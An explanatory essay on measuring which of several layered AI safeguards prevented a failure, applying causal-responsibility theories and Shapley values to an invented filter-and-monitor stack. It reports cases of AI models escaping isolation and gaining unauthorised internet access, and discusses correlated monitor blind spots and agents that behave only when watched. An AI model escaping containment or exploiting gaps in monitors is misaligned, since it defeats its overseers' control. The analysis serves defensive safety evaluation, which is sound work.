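# Measuring which safeguard actually prevented an AI failure

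## Layered safeguards and the question of which one worked

AI developers use several safeguards on their most capable systems. A safeguard, or layer, is one measure that can stop a harmful action or output. It may be a filter with fixed rules, a second AI model that monitors the first, a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) or a human reviewer. The safeguards around one system make up its stack, which is designed so that one safeguard can stop what another misses.

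When a system with several safeguards does not fail, it is hard to tell why. One safeguard may have prevented a failure while the rest added nothing, or several may each have been enough to prevent it. The system may also never have tried anything harmful, in which case the filters and monitors prevented nothing. Measuring which safeguard prevented a failure means telling these cases apart. Most of the methods come from older fields such as nuclear power and aviation, whose engineers have relied on layered barriers for decades.

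### What surrounds a current AI agent

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines AI agents as general-purpose systems that can act, plan and delegate with little or no human oversight. Suppose a company uses such an agent, and somebody gives it a task that would involve sending a confidential file to an outside address. An input filter may block the request before the model reads it. If the request gets through, the model's training may lead it to refuse. If the model goes ahead anyway, an action check can judge the proposed step before the computer carries it out, and a sandbox can block the agent's access to the outside address. A monitor reads the record of the agent's actions and can raise an alarm or pause the session, and a person then reviews the alarm and decides what to do. An output filter checks the text the agent returns to the user.

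OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a full stack of this sort. OpenAI wrote it after one of its research models got out of its isolated environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account, lists OpenAI's four layers. Alignment means getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring and response cover any unusual behaviour that still occurs.

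OpenAI changes how much it relies on each safeguard as a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Employees then use the model outside the isolated environment, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company relies more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers (programs that sort requests or actions into safe and dangerous). After public release, OpenAI adds retrospective investigations, which can combine evidence from several user accounts. The same monitor could therefore matter a great deal at one stage and little at another, so a measurement of its value is of little use unless the setting is also reported.

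Each of the four layers also has parts, so anyone who wants to credit "the monitor" or "the sandbox" with preventing a failure first has to decide how finely to divide the stack. OpenAI's research isolation alone combines a sandbox that restricts permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the monitoring layer starts with activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal signals, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation, and a human response. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar stack in a consumer product, a line of always-on agents that each have a protected workspace, rules for when they may act, and a separate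 check before they do.

Logs usually record human reviewers' decisions and filters' refusals. Training leaves almost no record, because when it works best, the model never attempts the harmful action. Counting recorded blocks therefore tends to understate the effect of training.

OpenAI says it keeps strict research controls partly because training involves huge numbers of operations that no person checks individually. Human reviewers mostly see what a monitor has flagged. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can still miss harmful actions that the monitor didn't flag, so monitoring and human review shouldn't be treated as independent chances to catch the same action.

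An incident on 20 September 2026 shows that it can be hard to tell which safeguard worked even when the timeline is clear. An agent in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI's isolation should have prevented. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work 2.5 hours after that. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The isolation clearly failed. If the response prevented something worse, that was due to both the monitor and the people who acted on its alarm. How much harm they prevented, if any, depends on what the agent would have gone on to do with its access, which the timeline doesn't show.

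Response speed is another component. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also halts output if the system itself goes down. Control Room does not detect problems itself, so it is useful only after a person or another part of the stack has detected one.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese

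Engineers call this kind of arrangement defence in depth. OpenAI uses the term for its own safeguards and says that if one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert people in time to intervene.

The best-known picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error and accidents. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and that a hazard does harm when they all happen to line up. Reason first proposed the model in 1990 and popularized it ten years later with a short paper in a medical journal, according to *Patient safety in dentistry*. The picture spread quickly. In April 2000, the safety expert Ronald Westrum told a US advisory committee about a conference at which six speakers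 in a row had shown it.

*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes the two types of holes that Reason distinguished. Active failures are errors or violations by front-line people, such as a reviewer who approves a harmful action by mistake. Latent failures lie in management decisions or flawed design and can go unnoticed for a long time. The September breach looks like the latent type because it began with a configuration error that existed before the agent found it.

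Reason (2000) used the Swiss cheese picture in an argument about blame. *Human error* contrasted blaming individuals for mistakes with looking at the conditions they work under, and the picture illustrated the second approach. It doesn't show how thick a slice is or how much it contributes, and critics have questioned whether it can support numbers at all. It also assumes that holes line up by chance, which is a poor description of an AI agent that searches for them.

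People do attach numbers to it, though, usually through a simple piece of arithmetic. Call the share of harmful cases that a safeguard fails to stop its miss rate, and call a harmful case that every safeguard misses a leak. For three safeguards with miss rates m₁, m₂ and m₃, the argument runs:

leak rate = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions, the leak rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Together they would match a single safeguard that misses only one harmful action in a thousand, and a fourth like them would cut leaks by another factor of ten. This approach is appealing because building a filter that misses 10% is much easier than building one that misses 0.1%.

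The multiplication is correct if the safeguards miss independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss the same case. Otherwise, the second number in the product has to be the second safeguard's miss rate on the cases the first one missed, and the third has to be the third safeguard's miss rate on the cases both of the others missed. These rates can be far higher than 10%, since a cleverly disguised action that gets past one monitor may well get past another. Three separate tests, each with a result of 10%, therefore show only that the leak rate is between zero, if no action gets past all three safeguards, and 10%, if all three miss exactly the same cases and the second and third add nothing. The 0.1% figure assumes independence, and how close real AI safeguards come to being independent has to be measured.

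### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Which safeguard worked?" can be about one event or about risk in general. For example, if an agent tried to send a file and the file did not leave, somebody may want to know what stopped it. The general question is how many more of the harmful actions the system might attempt would get through if the company removed a particular safeguard.

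How much a safeguard mattered in one incident can differ a lot from how much it reduces risk overall. A safeguard may have stopped a particular action on its own and still contribute little overall, because such actions are rare. Another may never appear in an incident report because some other layer always acts first, yet be the only protection against a type of action that has not come up so far. Investigators mostly need to know what stopped the particular action, while people planning for the future need to know how much each safeguard reduces risk. Planners may be tempted to infer this from the incident log because the log already exists.

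Developers also have to decide which safeguards to keep, because safeguards cost money, use computing time and interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods, after it had behaved in unwanted ways. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI improved the model's training, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions and can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since been trying to cut unnecessary interruptions without weakening protection, which requires some idea of what each safeguard adds.

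To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards helped as a whole, but it does not show how much each one contributed. OpenAI also notes that the model will not always attempt the same misaligned action in a replay. The company reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but better training, a better monitor, more attentive users and the small number of people with access could each explain this, alone or together.

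The same problem affects spending decisions. If a manager has the budget for one more safeguard, a weaker one of a different type could be a better choice than a near copy of a monitor already in place, which may add very little. The multiplication argument would still favor the near copy if it had the lowest miss rate.

People who have to vouch for an AI system can use a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. If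 a safety case cites three layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions and concludes that 0.1% get through, it assumes that the layers fail independently, which tests of each layer on its own cannot show.

### An invented stack of three safeguards

In an invented example, an AI agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions. Three safeguards check every action: a rule filter (A) and two similar model monitors (B and C). Each safeguard misses 100 actions (10%). A and B share 10 misses, A and C share 10, and B and C share 50. All three miss the same 5 actions, so those 5 are leaks and the stack stops the other 995.

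These totals determine the whole breakdown. The 10 actions that A and B both miss include the 5 leaks, so C catches the other 5. Similarly, A and C both miss 5 that B catches, and B and C both miss 45 that A catches. A alone misses 85 actions (100 − 5 − 5 − 5), B alone misses 45 (100 − 5 − 45 − 5), and C alone also misses 45. In total, 235 actions get past at least one safeguard, and all three catch the remaining 765.

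| A (rule filter) | B (monitor) | C (monitor) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| catches | catches | catches | 765 |
| misses | catches | catches | 85 |
| catches | misses | catches | 45 |
| catches | catches | misses | 45 |
| misses | misses | catches | 5 |
| misses | catches | misses | 5 |
| catches | misses | misses | 45 |
| misses | misses | misses | 5 |
| | | **Total** | **1,000** |

If the safeguards missed actions independently, every pair would share 10 misses and all three would share 1. The filter's misses are consistent with independence, since it shares 10 with each monitor and misses 5 of the 50 actions that both monitors miss, which is its usual 10%. But when either monitor, B or C, misses an action, the other misses it half the time. As a result, all three safeguards miss 5 actions, rather than the 1 expected from multiplying their miss rates.

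The table also contains more than an ordinary log would. In many real stacks, an action stops at the first safeguard that catches it, so the later ones never check it. If A runs first, then B, then C, the log will show 900 stops for A, 90 for B and 5 for C, which makes C look almost useless. If the company ran C first, the log would show 900 stops for C, even though none of the safeguards had changed. Filling in all eight rows requires running every safeguard on every action, including those that another has already stopped.

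The example also assumes that someone knows for certain which actions are harmful, that one catch is enough to stop an action, and that the 5 leaks are no worse than the actions the stack stopped. It leaves out false alarms. It also holds the 1,000 actions fixed, so the agent attempts the same things whichever safeguards it faces.

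## What it means for a safeguard to have prevented a failure

Under the but-for test, a safeguard prevented a failure if the failure would have happened without it. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." The test works well when no other safeguard would have stopped the failure. For example, if a filter blocks an outgoing email that nothing else would have stopped, the filter prevented the email from being sent.

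Applying the but-for test to the invented stack means removing one safeguard, keeping the action and the other two safeguards the same, and checking whether the action gets through. Removing only the rule filter (A) lets through 45 more actions, because both monitors miss them. Removing only monitor B lets through 5 more, and removing only monitor C lets through a different 5. So only 55 of the 995 stopped actions depended on a single safeguard. At least two safeguards catch each of the other 940, so those actions are still stopped when any one safeguard is removed. By the but-for test, no safeguard prevented those 940 harms, even though all of them would have happened without the stack.

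The test can also mislead a company that wants to save money by removing both monitors, B and C. Doing so would add 95 leaks, because the filter alone misses 100 actions and the full stack leaked 5. The company might expect only 10 more leaks, since the test gives B and C credit for 5 actions each.

*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) describes a similar problem with causes of harm. An assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a second poisoner would have poisoned it if the assassin had not. The victim would have died either way, so the death does not depend on the assassin's act, yet people judge that the assassin caused it.

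The but-for account still has defenders. Northcott's *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* argues that scientific practice gives ample reason to keep a simple version of the account. It also presents new cases with a backup in which experiments found that people's judgments do not contradict the account. The but-for test gives a company the right answer when it is considering removing exactly one safeguard, but the test works badly as an account of what each safeguard did.

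### A catch in front of a wall

Michael McDermott's *Redundant Causation* (1995) contains a puzzle that closely resembles the problem of stacked safeguards. Lewis retells it in *Causation as Influence* (2004). A fielder catches a ball. A little further along its path is a high, thick wall, and beyond the wall is a window. The puzzle is whether the catch prevented the ball from breaking the window.

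One argument for crediting the catch is by elimination. The fielder, the wall, or both kept the window safe. The ball never reached the wall, so the wall did not contribute, and the credit must go to the fielder. The philosopher Ned Hall makes a related argument about a bomber with two escort fighters. Billy shoots down an enemy interceptor, and Hillary would have shot it down if Billy had failed. If Billy had been the only escort, his shot would clearly have saved the bomber. Hall argues that Billy still gets that credit when there is a second pilot who plays no active part.

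The argument against crediting the fielder is that the window was never in danger. Without the catch, the ball would have hit the wall. A homeowner who paid the fielder to protect the window would have wasted the money.

Lewis thinks either answer is legitimate. He borrows a suggestion from John Collins's *Preemptive Prevention* that people's judgments depend on how far-fetched they find the possibility of the ball getting past the wall. They will credit the catch if they take seriously the chance that the ball would have cleared the wall or smashed through it, but not if they ignore that chance.

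If the backup is another fielder, its failure is no longer far-fetched, because fielders drop balls. The window then might or might not have survived without the first catch. Lewis makes the same point about Billy and Hillary. Once we allow that the interceptor could have evaded both of them, the bomber might not have got through without Billy.

Monitors B and C back up the filter, but 45 of the 900 actions that the filter catches would get past both monitors. An investigator who knows only that the filter caught an action should therefore put the chance that it would otherwise have got through at 5%. The investigator can also run the monitors on the blocked action to see whether either would have caught it, as at least one would for 855 of the 900. A sandbox with no network connection is a more reliable backup, although the agent that gained internet access at OpenAI in September 2026 got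 past isolation that should have stopped it. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the filter "prevented" a failure, because one uses the word to mean that the filter stopped the action and the other to mean that the action would have got through without the filter.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Two kinds of redundancy, preemption and overdetermination, need different treatment. In Hall's best-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have produced it. If both rocks had hit the bottle at the same moment, each with enough force to break it, the shattering would have been overdetermined.

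Preemption is the normal case in a stack of safeguards where the first one to catch an action stops it before the others check it. If all the safeguards check at the same time and any of them can stop the action, two simultaneous blocks overdetermine the result, because either would have been enough alone.

Most people agree that in the preemption case Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. Overdetermination is less clear. Lewis says that one might call each rock a cause, or only the combination, and he sets such cases aside as poor tests of a theory. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each rock is a cause by itself. For safeguards, saying that two monitors stopped a failure together is true, but it doesn't help someone decide which monitor to keep.

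We can't always tell from a log which kind of redundancy occurred. Lewis describes soldiers who hear a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and who obey the higher rank if orders conflict. Nothing interrupts the sergeant's order, but the soldiers advance because of the major's. We can tell because they would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Suppose that a monitor and a human reviewer both order a session to stop, and the software always follows the reviewer. The log would contain two stop orders and look like a case of overdetermination, although only the reviewer's order had any effect.

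### Halpern and Pearl's definition

In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define "actual cause" in a way that covers both kinds of redundancy. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as the blocking of one email. Their definition starts with a causal model, which is a set of variables and the equations that determine their values. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, the modeller replaces its equation with the new value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

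Take one of the 45 actions that the filter and monitor B catch and monitor C misses, and suppose that all the safeguards check it at once. Let A = 1 if the filter blocks the action, B = 1 if monitor B blocks it, and S = 1 if the action stops. C plays no part and can stay out of the model. The equation for S is:

S = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1; otherwise S = 0

The filter's block is an actual cause of the stop if it meets these conditions:

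1. Both events happened. The filter blocked the action, and the action stopped.
2. The outcome depends on the filter under some contingency. The modeller may change variables that are not on the path from the filter to the outcome. Set B to 0. The action now stops if A = 1 and gets through if A = 0.
3. The contingency leaves the filter's own effect intact. With A at its actual value of 1, the action must still stop when the modeller makes all or only some of the changes from condition 2, even after putting any variables on the path back to their actual values. Here A = 1 is enough to stop the action whatever B does.
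4. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. "The filter blocked the action and it was a Tuesday" fails, because the first half meets the other conditions alone.

The filter satisfies the conditions, and so does monitor B by the same reasoning. The but-for test is the special case in which condition 2 holds even when nothing else is changed.

Suppose instead that the filter runs first and monitor B checks only what the filter lets through. The model above would still credit both, because nothing in it represents the order. Halpern and Pearl had the same difficulty with Suzy and Billy, and solved it by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. For the stack, let A and B now mean that each safeguard is in place and able to catch this action, and add a variable for each actual block:

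BlockA = A
BlockB = 1 if B = 1 and BlockA = 0; otherwise BlockB = 0
S = 1 if BlockA = 1 or BlockB = 1; otherwise S = 0

In the actual event, BlockA is 1 and BlockB is 0. The filter still qualifies as a cause, under the contingency that monitor B is absent. To make monitor B matter, the modeller has to remove the filter by setting A to 0. Condition 3 then fails, because if BlockB goes back to its actual value of 0, nothing stops the action even though monitor B is in place. Monitor B is therefore not a cause, which agrees with the ordinary judgment about Billy.

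Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model can distinguish a cause from its backup only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the effect. An investigator would normally get that value from the log, so a log that records only that an action stopped is not enough to identify which safeguard stopped it.

In the invented stack, the number of stopped actions credited to each safeguard varies greatly with the definition, as this table shows.

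| Definition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Actual cause, all safeguards check at once | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Actual cause, A runs first, then B, then C | 900 | 90 | 5 |

When the safeguards run in order, the actual causes are exactly the stops in the log. The log is therefore a fair record of what stopped each action, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the safeguards changed. Hitchcock makes a similar distinction between predicting the results of a change, for which the equations are enough, and assigning responsibility afterwards, when people judge which event caused which. A company planning its next stack of safeguards needs to predict the results of a change, so it needs the equations.

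The verdict depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. That is reasonable when the parties are neutral, but a team that wants to keep its own monitor could choose a model that leaves out the order of events and get credit for 900 stops instead of 90.

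Andreas and Guenther (2022) drop the but-for comparison. They remove the information about whether the effect occurred, then check whether the candidate cause brings it about. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation to define, and thinks philosophers should describe the many ways events can be connected. This view fits safeguards, where we can ask about a single event or about risk in general.

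### Causes in fault trees

Safety engineers already use diagrams that resemble these models. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back through AND and OR combinations of component failures. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of failures that is enough to produce the unwanted event.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, July 2026) translates fault trees into Halpern and Pearl's models. Its example is a lock in Utrecht, the Netherlands, that opens for migrating fish. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see fish, and the lock operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. The minimal cut sets are therefore the electricity failure alone, and the public's and operator's failures together.

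A minimal cut set is a way the system could fail. Caltais and colleagues prove that if all the failures in a minimal cut set have occurred, each of them is an actual cause of the unwanted event. They do not count the set itself as a cause. (The introduction to one part of the paper states the theorem the wrong way round, but the theorem itself and the conclusion agree.) The result holds for both the original Halpern-Pearl definition and the updated one, which has the four conditions above.

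It matters that the whole set has occurred. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is paying attention. The public's failure belongs to a minimal cut set, yet in this tree it did not cause the lock to stay shut, because the operator did not fail. Two trees that fail under exactly the same combinations may also have different actual causes if their layouts differ, because the definition lets the modeller intervene on intermediate steps. Caltais and colleagues regard this as useful, since an intermediate step may fail for a reason that the model left out.

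In the invented stack, the unwanted event is a leak, which happens when A, B and C all miss. Those three misses together form the only minimal cut set. In each of the 5 leaks, every miss is an actual cause, and every miss also passes the but-for test because a single catch would have prevented the leak. This makes leaks much easier to explain than stops.

Caltais and colleagues analyse the stops by swapping the ANDs and ORs, so an action stops if A OR B OR C catches it. Each catch is a minimal cut set by itself, so every safeguard that catches an action is a cause of the stop. A later, modified version of the definition gives a different answer because it lets the modeller hold other variables only at their actual values, so the modeller cannot suppose that monitor B missed an action it caught. If the filter and monitor B both catch an action, the two catches together are a cause, but neither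 is a cause alone.

These trees contain only ANDs and ORs, so they cannot represent that monitor B did not check an action because the filter had already blocked it. They therefore suit safeguards that check at the same time.

### Degrees of responsibility

A definition that gives three safeguards full credit for the same stop is rather generous. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, refine it by counting how much would have to change before the outcome depended on one candidate alone:

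degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make it decisive. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1. The degrees in the close election add up to 6, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Shapley values, from game theory, are one way to get shares.

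When all three safeguards check an action at once, a safeguard has a degree of 1 if only it catches the action, 1/2 if one other safeguard also does, and 1/3 if all three do. An investigator who knows only that the filter caught an action can average over these possibilities. Of the filter's 900 catches, 45 are caught by no monitor, 90 by one monitor, and 765 by both. The expected degree is (45 × 1 + 90 × 1/2 + 765 × 1/3) / 900, or about 0.38. Chockler and Halpern call such an average the degree of blame when it is based on what a person knew, or should have known, before acting.

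When the filter blocks an action before monitor B can check it, the filter's degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies the modeller allows. If the modeller holds monitor B at what it actually did, which was to block nothing, the stop depends on the filter alone and the degree is 1. This setting amounts to imagining that the filter is gone and that monitor B runs but misses the action. Chockler and Halpern note that such a setting may be unreasonable if the backup never misses, but a 10% miss rate justifies allowing it. If the setting is not allowed, the modeller has to remove monitor B to make the stop depend on the filter, and the degree falls to 1/2. If the modeller will not remove monitor B either, the filter is no longer a cause and its degree is 0. The dispute about the fielder and the wall is therefore about which settings to allow.

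A high degree of responsibility is a warning sign for a designer. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 has no backup. The filter has no backup for the 45 actions that both monitors miss. The stack could lose any two safeguards and still stop the 765 actions that all three catch.

There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group, using a game in which players counted triangles. The measure predicted people's judgments better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right number. This is a reason to use the measure in an incident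 report that outsiders have to understand, but it is not evidence that the measure tracks risk.

### The probability of necessity

All these definitions assume that the investigator knows what the other safeguards would have done. Often nobody does, and the best available answer is a probability. Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both did occur. For a safeguard:

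PN = P(harm would have occurred without the safeguard, given that it was on and no harm occurred)

No log contains this number, because nobody observes the same event both with and without the safeguard. Halpern and Pearl mention work by Tian and Pearl (2000) on estimating it from data. The standard formula needs two assumptions. One is that there is no confounding: whether the safeguard was on must have nothing to do with how dangerous the actions were. Switching it on and off at random achieves this. The other is monotonicity, which means that the safeguard never causes a harm that would not have happened without it. Then:

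PN = [P(no harm, safeguard on) − P(no harm, safeguard off)] / P(no harm, safeguard on)

The stack stops 99.5% of harmful actions with the filter on, and the monitors stop 95% with it off. The filter's probability of necessity is therefore (0.995 − 0.950) / 0.995, or about 4.5% (45 out of 995). Each monitor's is about 0.5% (5 out of 995).

Either assumption can fail. If a company switches the filter on mainly for risky work, the periods with the filter will contain more dangerous actions, and a simple comparison will make the filter look less useful than it is. Monotonicity fails if reviewers pay less attention because they trust the filter. The 5 leaks with the filter on might then be actions that careful reviewers would have stopped, and the filter might have prevented all 50 leaks that occur without it. Without monotonicity, the test results are consistent with any probability of necessity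 from 45/995 to 50/995, or 4.5% to 5.0%. That range is narrow because leaks are rare in this example. It would be much wider for a safeguard that stops many harms and causes many others.

The 4.5% probability is also an average over a group of events. For each stop in the table, we know whether the filter was necessary. It was for 45 actions and wasn't for the other 950. Anyone who knows which safeguards would have caught a particular action should use that instead of the average. A real monitor built on a language model may judge the same action differently if run twice, so even for a single action there may be only a probability that the filter was necessary.

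### Safeguards that never act, and safeguards that delay

A monitor can prevent harm without blocking anything, because an agent or user who knows it is there may not attempt the harmful action. The but-for test counts this effect if the number of attempts can change in the comparison, but the invented table keeps that number fixed. Suppose the agent attempted 200 more actions of the same kind once the filter was removed. Both monitors would miss the same 5% of them, so the company would see 10 more leaks on top of the 45 that the table predicts.

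Deterrence also creates redundancy within a single safeguard. Suppose an agent does not attempt a harmful action because it knows about a monitor that would catch the action. If the agent did not know about the monitor, it would try, and the monitor would stop it. If the monitor were broken but the agent still believed it worked, the agent would not try. Neither the agent's knowledge nor the monitor's ability passes the but-for test, although the harm would occur if both were missing.

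Halpern and Pearl's definition works well when an agent behaves because it knows about a monitor, if the causal model includes a variable for whether the monitor actually blocked something. The agent's knowledge is then an actual cause of the good outcome. The monitor's ability to catch things is a backup that had no effect, like Billy's rock, which arrives after Suzy's has already broken the bottle. A dummy monitor would have worked just as well as long as the agent believed it was real. To estimate the probability of necessity, a company would have to vary what the agent believes about the monitor. Switching the monitor off without the agent's knowledge would measure only the monitor's ability to catch things.

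Lewis discusses a case in which a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and is ready to take control of his brain if necessary. She reads his brain, sees that he will do what she wants anyway, and does nothing. Jones knows nothing about her, and his own state of mind causes his behaviour. A well-trained model with an idle monitor may be like Jones, in which case the credit belongs to the training. But an agent that behaves well only because of the monitor would produce the same log, with no attempts and no blocks.

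When a safeguard only delays a failure, whether it prevented the failure depends on what counts as the failure. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Bennett thinks it absurd to say that the rain caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives a more exact answer, that the rain caused there to be a fire in June instead of May but did not cause there to be a fire. Lewis, however, counts the rain as one of the fire's causes. He holds that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first always causes the third, and the rain left an unburnt forest, which made the June fire possible.

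Suppose a limit on how fast an agent can copy files delays a leak of company files from Monday to Friday. Anyone counting prevented failures has to set a deadline first, because the limit gets full credit if the count stops on Wednesday and none if it runs to the end of the week. A delay can also give people time to act. If an employee notices the copying on Wednesday and revokes the agent's access, the files never leave the company, and both the limit and the employee pass the but-for test.

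## Dividing credit among overlapping safeguards

The invented stack stopped 995 harmful actions. There are at least four ways to score each safeguard's contribution. Each score counts the extra actions stopped when that safeguard is added, but the scores differ in which other safeguards are already in place.

A safeguard's solo catches are the failures it stops with no others in place. Its log credit is the number it stops when the safeguards run in their usual order. Its marginal contribution is the number of extra failures that leak through if a company removes only that safeguard, which equals what it contributes when added last. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the safeguards could be added.

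| Score | A (filter) | B (monitor) | C (monitor) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo catches | 900 | 900 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Log credit, order A, B, C | 900 | 90 | 5 | 995 |
| Log credit, order B, C, A | 45 | 900 | 50 | 995 |
| Marginal contribution | 45 | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| Shapley value | 345 | 325 | 325 | 995 |

Solo catches add up to far more than 995 because they count most actions two or three times. Marginal contributions add up to only 55 because they leave out every action that at least two safeguards catch. Monitor B stops 900 actions when used alone, but it adds only 90 if the filter is already there, 50 if monitor C is, and 5 if both are. Mathematicians call this pattern of diminishing returns submodularity. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) gives coverage functions as the standard example. A coverage function counts everything that at least one member of a group covers, so the number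 of stopped actions is a coverage function as long as one catch is enough to stop an action.

When a harmful action has to get past many safeguards, the marginal contribution of each one can be close to zero. Demidont (2026), in *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, modelled 11 barriers that a person has to get past to correct an unfair automated decision. In the model, only 0.0018% of people get past all of them, and removing any one barrier raises that by at most 0.0054 percentage points. The model's inputs are rough, but the same arithmetic applies to 11 safeguards against harmful actions, where each safeguard would look dispensable even though together they stop almost everything.

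Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the safeguards prevented together. Suppose a monitor can only raise alarms, a reviewer acts only on alarms, and together they stop 100 actions. Removing either one would let all 100 through, so their marginal contributions add up to 200. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they divide cases of a disease among its risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) describes a study of a childhood brain tumour that attributed 79.1% of cases to two factors jointly. The separate figures, each adjusted for the other factor, were 55.8% and 52.1%, which add up to 107.9% of cases.

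### Calculating the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, devised the value for games in which players gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For safeguard i in a stack of n safeguards:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

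The sum runs over every set S of the other safeguards, including the empty set. |S| is the number of safeguards in the set, and v(S) is the number of harmful actions that they stop. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the safeguards in S come before i. With three safeguards, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others. This gives:

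A = 1/3 × 900 + 1/6 × 90 + 1/6 × 90 + 1/3 × 45 = 345

B = 1/3 × 900 + 1/6 × 90 + 1/6 × 50 + 1/3 × 5 = 325

Monitor C has the same numbers as monitor B, so it also gets 325.

There is an easier way to get these values, which is to take one action at a time. In any order, the credit for an action goes to whichever safeguard comes first among those that would catch it. If k safeguards would catch it, each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/k on average. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the web sources behind an AI-generated answer, proves a general version of this rule for coverage games. The filter shares 765 actions with both monitors and 90 with one monitor, and catches 45 alone:

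A = 765/3 + 90/2 + 45 = 345

B = 765/3 + 130/2 + 5 = 325

When all the safeguards check at once, these fractions are also Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. A safeguard's Shapley value is therefore the sum of its degrees of responsibility over all the stopped actions. The filter's average degree of 0.38 is its Shapley value of 345 divided by its 900 catches.

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value differ when stopping an action takes more than one safeguard. Suppose an action stops only if monitor B or monitor C raises an alarm and a reviewer then acts. In this case, both monitors raise an alarm and the reviewer acts. The reviewer has a degree of responsibility of 1, and each monitor has 1/2, because the other monitor would have to fail before it became decisive. These add up to 2. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the reviewer and 1/6 for each monitor, which add up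 to 1. According to *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), the measures differ because the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest set of changes that makes a participant decisive, while a Shapley-based score counts every combination in which the participant matters.

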